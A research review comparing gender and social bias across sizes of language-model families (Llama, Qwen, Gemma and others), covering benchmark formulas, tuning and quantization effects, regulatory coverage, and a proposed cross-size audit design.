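Both studies therefore suggest that larger models treat women more leniently, in families from two developers. It is less clear whether this leniency is closely related to associations like the one between "nurse" and "she". A model could treat women more leniently because its training text does, or because its tuning rewarded special care toward groups that often face discrimination. If tuning is the cause, the gap may be wider in larger models because they absorb that tuning more fully.

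### Masculinity norms

A model can agree with a stereotype more than another model in its family does, yet rely on it less. In *Real Men are Tough*, Leonardelli, Casula and colleagues (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models with the Male Role Norms Inventory, a psychological questionnaire of 49 statements about how men should behave, such as "When the going gets tough, men should get tough". Only two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, are from the same family.

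First the models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The 70B model agreed less than the 8B. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, because Leonardelli and colleagues counted a refusal as the strongest disagreement, and the 8B refused 8 statements while the 70B refused 14. Scoring refusals as neutral would raise the 8B's average by about 0.49 points and the 70B's by about 0.86, narrowing the gap by 0.37 points.

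The indirect test uses 147 short scenarios about a man and a woman in a difficult situation. In the ambiguous version, one of them talks about pushing through without complaint and the other about slowing down to recover, but the text doesn't reveal who said which. The model has to choose which of the two is more likely to believe that men should get tough, and the correct answer is that there isn't enough information. If $n_{\text{man}}$ and $n_{\text{woman}}$ are the numbers of times it picks each person in $N$ questions, the bias is

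$$\frac{n_{\text{man}} - n_{\text{woman}}}{N}$$

Larger models had a higher score here even though they also abstained more often. Abstaining pulls the score toward zero, so they must have been considerably more one-sided when they did choose. For example, if a small model picked the man 55 times in 100 and the woman 40 times, it would score 0.15. If a large model picked the man 65 times and the woman 15 times, it would score 0.50. Excluding abstentions, the small model would have picked the man 58% of the time and the large one 81%.

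Two controls suggest that the effect is about gender. When Leonardelli and colleagues called the people "Person A" and "Person B", the models still guessed but picked each about equally often. When the researchers kept the man and the woman but removed the remarks about toughness, the models still leaned toward the man, but less strongly. The main results also held in Italian.

When the text made clear who said what, the trend in mistakes across sizes reversed. Mentioning gender lowered accuracy in every model, but mainly in the smaller ones. So the smaller models more often gave the stereotypical answer despite clear evidence against it, while the larger ones gave it mostly when there was no evidence. The older models that Tal and colleagues tested behaved somewhat similarly, in that larger models made fewer errors but a higher share of those errors was stereotypical.

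It is debatable whether the indirect test measures bias. Men may be more likely than women to believe that men should be tough, and a model that has learned this would favour the man if it had to guess. The model's error is guessing when the prompt allows it not to. A larger model that has learned more accurately who tends to hold such views would look more biased on this test, which fits the idea that large models match patterns in text more closely.

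The gap between stated views and indirect choices resembles the one in Llama 3.1 405B, which seldom endorsed stereotypes but followed them when pairing words. But the evidence that the gap widens with model size comes from one pair of instruction-tuned models, so the widening could be due to pre-training, tuning, or both.

### How much comes from tuning

Separating the effect of model size from that of instruction tuning requires base and instruction-tuned models at several sizes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of Qwen2.5 model at five sizes in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*. They studied a tendency to give kinder or more socially approved answers than people do, so their result bears on gender only indirectly.

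They gave each model the profiles of real survey respondents and had it answer questions as those people would, then compared the answers with the real ones. The questions have $N$ options, ordered from least to most benevolent. If $F_i$ is the share of the model's answers on option $i$ and $G_i$ is the share of people's answers, the bias is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{i}{N}\,(F_i - G_i)$$

For instance, if a question has four options and the model moves 10% of respondents up by one option, the bias is 0.10 × 1/4 = 0.025. The average across the models in the study's main comparison is 0.027, so the effect is small, though fairly consistent.

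Instruction tuning raised the bias at 1.5B, 7B, 14B and 32B, most of all at 32B, and lowered it slightly at 3B. A base model and its tuned version share the same pre-training, so differences in pre-training text between sizes can't explain these changes. Tuning seems to shift larger models' answers more, though the shift doesn't grow with every increase in size.

Some of the change could still come from the test. A base model that picks options more or less at random would also get a bias score, which would depend only on how the real respondents answered. If people mostly chose the most benevolent option, random answers would seem less benevolent than people's, and tuning would appear to add benevolence merely by making the model answer properly. Comparing the base models' answers with random choices at each size would show how much this affects the results.

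The same could be true of gender. When Llama 3.1 70B agrees with fewer masculinity norms than the 8B, it may associate men with toughness less strongly, or it may just have learned more thoroughly which answers people approve of. Its indirect choices make the second explanation more likely.

Tuning can also limit what a test of answers detects. Li and colleagues rewrote the profiles to describe selfish people who tolerate harm, and had three tuned models answer as those people. The models' answers on social desirability, helpfulness toward others and aversion to harm never became less benevolent than those of the real respondents. These answers therefore can't show whether the models still encode less benevolent attitudes.

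The nearest comparison on gender itself covers only one model size. Si and colleagues ran base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B on GAMA-Bench and found that the tuned models were often more punitive toward men, relative to women, than the base model. So tuning doesn't necessarily make a model more even-handed. Reasoning didn't reliably narrow the gap in how models treated men and women, and sometimes widened it. But in Li and colleagues' study, reasoning before answering reduced the benevolence bias in all three models tested.

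### One group per prompt or two

Whether larger models show more or less gender bias can depend on how a test presents the groups. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.69 between model size and gender bias on StereoSet when the model is prompted to compare the groups directly. On BBQ, with each group shown alone, the correlation is −0.24.

By the usual 5% standard, a correlation of 0.69 is statistically significant with as few as nine models, while one of −0.24 needs almost seventy, far more than studies of this kind normally test. It would therefore be risky to read the negative value as evidence that larger models are less biased. The models also come from several families, so both correlations mix the effect of size with other differences between the models. The two figures come from different benchmarks as well as different formats, so format alone may not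 explain the contrast between them.

There is reason to expect the prompt format to matter, though. When a prompt names a woman and a man and asks which of them is the nurse, the model can show an association only through its choice, so a model that chooses erratically will look unbiased. Larger models choose more consistently, so their bias scores can rise even if the association is no stronger. When each prompt names only one group, bias is measured as the difference between two separate answers, and erratic answers create differences that a test may count as bias. Llama 3 8B's 265 mismatches are probably an example.

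Most of the disagreement about size in this kind of test fits that account. McBE's scenario selection and the masculinity scenarios offer a direct choice, and larger models look more biased on both. The label-only moral judgements show one character at a time, and smaller models look worse on them. Two results don't fit it. GAMA-Bench also presents the man and the woman in separate prompts, but its gap grew with size. When Llama 3.1 models gave their reasoning, their moral judgements also leaned further toward women as size increased. Erratic answers should favour neither gender, so those two results must have another cause.

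A fairer comparison would ask models of every size the same questions in both formats, then repeat each question with an irrelevant change, such as a new name of the same gender. Researchers could measure how much each model's answers vary after the irrelevant change and subtract that from the effect of changing the gender. Bajaj and colleagues' name check comes close to this, but it covers only one model, whose size is undisclosed.

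## What an audit of one model size shows about the others

Suppose a company has audited the 70B model in a family and wants to use the 8B because it is cheaper to run. The audit might show which way the 8B is biased, which of its stereotypes are strongest, how strong they are, or whether it would pass the same audit. Some of these findings can hold for the 8B when others don't. If the 70B scores 0.4 for nurses, 0.2 for librarians and −0.3 for electricians, and the 8B scores 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6, the directions and the ranking are the same and the correlation between the two models' scores is 1. But if any score beyond ±0.5 fails a model, the 70B would pass and the 8B would fail.

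EuroGEST found something like this in real models: every size leaned toward the stereotypes, but the larger ones leaned further.

### Bias Similarity Measurement

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) is the broadest attempt to compare biases across models. It covers 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families, tested on over a million prompts. The open models range from 3B to 70B parameters, and most were tested in both base and instruction-tuned versions.

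They relied mainly on two benchmarks, BBQ and UnQover. Both ask ambiguous questions about two people, but only BBQ offers "unknown" as an answer, so UnQover is a forced choice. (The researchers also tried open-ended sentences, but some models failed to complete more than 80% of them properly.)

On BBQ, the bias score combines how often a model answers with how one-sided its answers are:

$$\text{lean} = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{stereotypical}}}{n_{\text{answered}}} - 1, \qquad \text{score} = (1 - a) \times \text{lean}$$

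Here $a$ is the share of ambiguous questions to which the model correctly answers "unknown". Both figures are then multiplied by 100. If a model picks a person in 40 of 100 ambiguous questions, and picks the stereotypical person in 30 of those 40, its lean is 50 and its score is 20. A negative score means the model picks the other person more often.

Jeong and colleagues also measured accuracy on questions with a clear answer, how often tuning turned a biased answer into "unknown", and how far apart two models' overall answer counts are. For some models they compared activations too, using centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each pair of prompts $i$ and $j$, let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of their activations in one model and $L_{ij}$ the similarity in the other, both after centring. Then

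$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two models have the same pattern of similarities between prompts. On the gender questions, matching layers of base and tuned models scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Jeong and colleagues conclude that tuning mostly teaches models to abstain and leaves their internal representations largely intact.

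That agrees with what Bouchouchi and colleagues found, but CKA is weaker evidence for it than their gender direction. The prompts differ in many ways besides gender, so CKA could stay close to 1 even if the encoding of gender changed considerably. These CKA results also provide no evidence about size, because all five models have between 7B and 12B parameters and each comparison is between a base model and its own tuned version. CKA doesn't require models of equal width, so it could compare an 8B model with a 70B one.

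### A worked audit

The table gives the BBQ results for Llama 3.1 70B and 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The average covers gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion, and the other columns cover only gender. Dividing the score by the lean gives the share of ambiguous questions answered.

| Model | Average score | Gender score | Share answered | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 0.42 | 2.89 | 35% | 8.2 |
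| 8B base | 18.59 | 27.16 | 60% | 45.2 |
| 3B base | 11.95 | 25.30 | 70% | 36.3 |
| 70B tuned | −0.15 | −0.34 | 12% | −2.8 |
| 8B tuned | 1.38 | 2.31 | 27% | 8.5 |
| 3B tuned | 15.71 | 19.91 | 59% | 33.6 |

(The scores for the four categories actually average 18.09 for the 8B base model and 15.21 for the tuned 3B, so two of the published averages are probably misprints. The difference doesn't matter here.)

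Suppose an auditor passes any model with an average score between −5 and 5. The tuned 70B passes easily and the tuned 8B also passes, but the tuned 3B fails, so an auditor who judged all three by the 70B would be wrong about the 3B. The 70B's result is even less useful to a company that wants to fine-tune a base model itself, because the base 70B passes while the base 8B and 3B both fail by a wide margin.

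Gemma 3 has a similar pattern. The tuned 27B and 12B models average 0.07 and 0.15, but the 4B model averages 5.83. Tuning moved the 4B model from an anti-stereotypical score to a stereotypical one.

The average can also hide a bias in the model the auditor tested. The base 70B's average of 0.42 combines a positive score for gender with small negative scores for nationality and ethnicity, which partly cancel it out.

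Some findings do carry over. In all three base models, gender has the highest score of the four categories, and that score is on the stereotypical side. An auditor who found this in the 70B model would have correctly guessed where to look in the smaller models, but would have greatly underestimated how strong their bias was.

The comparison shows that a result for the 70B may not hold for a smaller model a customer might choose. It doesn't show that parameter count is the reason, because Meta made the 3B, unlike the other two, by pruning and distillation, and may also have tuned it differently.

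Some of the small models' bias may also be due to difficulty with the test. GPT-2, by far the weakest model in the study, has a lean between 94 and 98 in all four categories (gender, nationality, ethnicity and religion). This is more likely to come from some pattern in how it chooses options, which the score counts as stereotyping, than from almost perfect stereotypes in every category. The 3B model also had low accuracy on questions with a clear answer, so a similar pattern could have inflated its bias score.

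Jeong and colleagues say the 3B's average score rose after tuning because more anti-stereotypical than stereotypical answers became "unknown". Their counts don't support this well, because they show that pattern for gender, where the score fell, and the opposite pattern for ethnicity and religion, where it rose. The counts leave out questions that went from "unknown" to a stereotypical answer, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers also suggest that small models lack the representational capacity for tuning to correct their biases, but they didn't compare the activations of any model below 7B.

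### What abstention hides

Tuning lowered the 8B model's gender score from 27.16 to 2.31. If the model had only answered fewer questions, with the same lean as before, the score would have been about 12. So more than half of the drop came from answering fewer questions, and the rest came from a smaller lean.

A lean is also harder to measure when a model rarely answers. The tuned 70B model answered about 12% of 2,836 ambiguous gender questions, or roughly 340. That gives the estimated lean a standard error of more than 5 points, so an estimate of −2.8 could reflect a moderate bias in either direction. An auditor can conclude that the model seldom guesses, but not that its guesses are unbiased.

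Forced choice shows more of what happens when a model has to answer. Jeong and colleagues count how often each model gives each kind of answer and compare the counts $u$ and $v$ of two models using the cosine distance:

$$d = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if two models give each answer in the same proportions and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model picked the woman in 90% of questions and another picked her in 10%, the distance between them would be 0.78.

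| Pair of models | Gender, BBQ | Gender, UnQover |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B, base | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, base | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B, tuned | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The tuned 3B and 8B models look almost the same on BBQ, which allows abstention, because they answer "unknown" so often. They differ widely on UnQover, which forces a choice. The base models differ on BBQ, where they abstain at different rates, but match on UnQover. An auditor who used only one format would therefore reach the wrong conclusion about either the tuned or the base models.

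Forced choice has its own problem, which is that a model may pick neither answer. In the Llama 3 pair, the tuned 70B sometimes replied "unknown" on UnQover even though this wasn't an option. Those replies probably account for most of the 0.98. When a model picks neither answer, the auditor can instead compare the probabilities it assigns to the two.

Two models can have a distance of zero and still have different stereotypes. A model that always picks the woman for nurses and the man for electricians could have the same totals as one that picks between them at random. The auditor has to compare the models occupation by occupation to find out whether associations carry over.

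### Bias profiles within a series

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024) compared gender bias in 22 open models that take images as input and have 1B to 34B parameters. It used 5,000 photographs, half of women and half of men. The researchers removed photographs that gave away the person's job, then asked the models whether the person had a certain trait or skill or would suit a certain occupation. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". For each of 20 traits, 21 skills and 40 occupations, the bias is the average probability of "yes" for men minus that for women.

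Within most series, these bias profiles correlated strongly between models for traits and occupations, but less strongly for skills. The exceptions were the two smallest models, InternVL2-1B and MobileVLM-1.7B. MobileVLM-1.7B also had trouble with the task. It gave only about 70% of its probability to the permitted answers and recognised occupations less accurately than most of the other models.

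This is the best evidence that an audit of one size can be useful for another, but it has two weaknesses. Many models in the same series contain different language models. InternVL2-1B uses Alibaba's Qwen2-0.5B, for instance, and InternVL2-4B uses Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of size. The models may also resemble each other because they all reflect the real labour market. In the InternVL2 and Bunny series, the occupation biases correlated above 0.7 with the share of women in each occupation in the United States. If models from different series correlate just as strongly, knowing that two models belong to the same series doesn't help predict one's biases from the other's.

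A strong correlation also gives little information about how strong the bias is. In the same two series, larger models tended to show significant bias for more occupations. An auditor could use one model's results to predict which occupations will be a problem in another, but not how many will exceed a threshold.

Results from one vendor's model are a poor guide to another's. Bolzoni and Capraro (2026), in *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, tested ten models from nine vendors. In one task, they gave the models short phrases in a child's style, such as one about a favourite doll or action figure, and asked them to imagine the writer. They scored each answer from 0 (the stereotypical gender) to 1 (the opposite one). Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.31 for feminine phrases and 0.01 for masculine ones, so it almost never attributed a masculine phrase to a girl. Mistral Small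 4 showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.16 for feminine phrases and 0.39 for masculine ones.

In the other task, the models rated from 1 to 7 whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. For abuse, GPT-5.5's ratings averaged 6.10 when the victim was a man and 1.04 when the victim was a woman. Llama 4 Scout always answered 1 and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7, so neither showed a gender gap, though a constant answer could hide one just as abstention does. The gap for abuse differed even between two models from the same vendor, at 5.52 points in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.27 in Claude Fable 5. Each rating comes from a single question asked 50 times, so another wording might change the result.

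This doesn't show that the vendor always matters more than size, because Bolzoni and Capraro didn't compare sizes. On BBQ, the tuned Llama 3.1 70B, Google's Gemma 2 27B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini have gender scores within 0.4 points of one another, while the tuned 3B and 70B Llama models are 20 points apart. This is partly because abstention pulls the scores of all the stronger models toward zero.

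### Mitigation and compression

A fix for bias that works in the model a company tested may work less well at other sizes. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) tested seven fixes on five sizes of Qwen2.5. Four prompted the model to avoid bias, for example by asking it to reason step by step or review its first answer, and three retrained it. The results of retraining stayed about the same across sizes, but prompting worked better the larger the model was, so an instruction that works in a large model may do much less in a small one.

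The score is the percentage of ambiguous BBQ questions on which the model either abstains or picks the anti-stereotypical person. A model that always answers and has no bias gets 50, and one that always goes against the stereotype gets 100. Higher scores can come from abstention or from a reversed bias. The results combine nine kinds of bias, so they may not hold for gender alone.

For Qwen2.5-7B, step-by-step reasoning raised the score from 44.3 to 87.2. Two of the three retraining methods changed the score by less than one point, so it isn't surprising that retraining showed no trend with size. The third, which subtracts the weight changes learned from biased examples, raised the score to 64.6 but lowered accuracy on a reading test by 14.5 percentage points. An audit after mitigation therefore needs to test general abilities as well as bias.

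Quantization, which compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, can also change its biases. A 70B model needs about 35 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, instead of 140 GB at 16. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) compared ten models, including Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B, with 50 quantized versions. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased even when the overall score didn't change significantly. The 4-bit versions had four to six times as many significant changes in overall score as the 8-bit versions.

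Answers changed most often when the original model was uncertain, and larger models weren't consistently more stable. Bias against some social groups rose by as much as 18.6% while bias against others fell by up to 14.1%, so a stable average can hide changes for particular groups. An audit of the full-precision 70B may therefore miss changes in the 4-bit copy that a customer runs, even though both models are the same size.

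The study also shows how much results depend on the way researchers read a model's answers, a difference that can be enough to make two audits of the same model disagree. Hua and colleagues selected the option whose words had the highest average probability, and on BBQ the models gave "unknown" a probability close to zero. The models' typical uncertainty was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the value when two of three options are equally likely and the third is ruled out (log 2 / log 3). BBQ was therefore close to a forced choice, although it is supposed to allow abstention.

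### What the rules cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of automated tools used to screen candidates. The auditor compares selection rates. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. The law applies to the tool and has no provision on the size of the model inside it, so it is unclear whether an audit remains valid after a vendor replaces a 70B model with an 8B one.

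The EU AI Act likewise applies its requirements for recruitment software to the whole system. The provider has to identify the version in its documentation, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. Switching to a smaller model could count as a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it and it affects compliance. Developers of general-purpose models generally have to document the number of parameters, but the Act doesn't require them to publish bias scores for each size.

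Developers differ in whether they report bias scores for each model size. Google's model card for Gemma 2 lists results on BBQ and other bias benchmarks separately for the 2B, 9B and 27B models. Meta's card for Llama 3.1 compares three sizes on general abilities but gives no bias scores.

### A minimal audit across sizes

A company that uses only one model should test that model with the precision and instructions it will use in practice. A developer making a claim about a whole family needs to test at least the smallest model, the largest and one in between. The smallest is essential because it was the exception in Llama, Gemma 3 and two of the vision-language series. Models made by pruning or distillation need their own test, whatever their size.

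Each model should answer the same ambiguous questions with and without an "unknown" option, with the two people in both orders. The auditor can then report how often the model abstains, and how far its answers lean when it can abstain and when it must choose. Questions with a clear answer show whether the model can do the task. To compare sizes, the auditor should correlate the models' scores for individual occupations, then compare that correlation with the one between two halves of the questions within one model. Without this comparison, the auditor can't tell whether a low correlation between sizes is just noise.

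With BBQ's gender questions, this comes to about 17,000 prompts per model: 2,836 ambiguous questions in two formats and two orders, plus the same number of unambiguous ones in one format and two orders. Computation per prompt is roughly proportional to parameter count, so adding a 3B and an 8B model to an audit of a 70B adds only about 16% to the computing cost. Also testing a 4-bit copy of each model doubles the total number of prompts. Writing questions that fit the intended use, such as screening job applications, will probably cost more than running them.

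An audit of three sizes can still miss an exception between them. For example, an audit of Qwen2.5 at 3B, 14B and 72B would have missed the 32B model's good result on CoBia. BBQ also has too few questions about any single occupation for precise comparisons. Even a careful audit describes only the models that the developer released, so a retrained 8B model would need a new audit.
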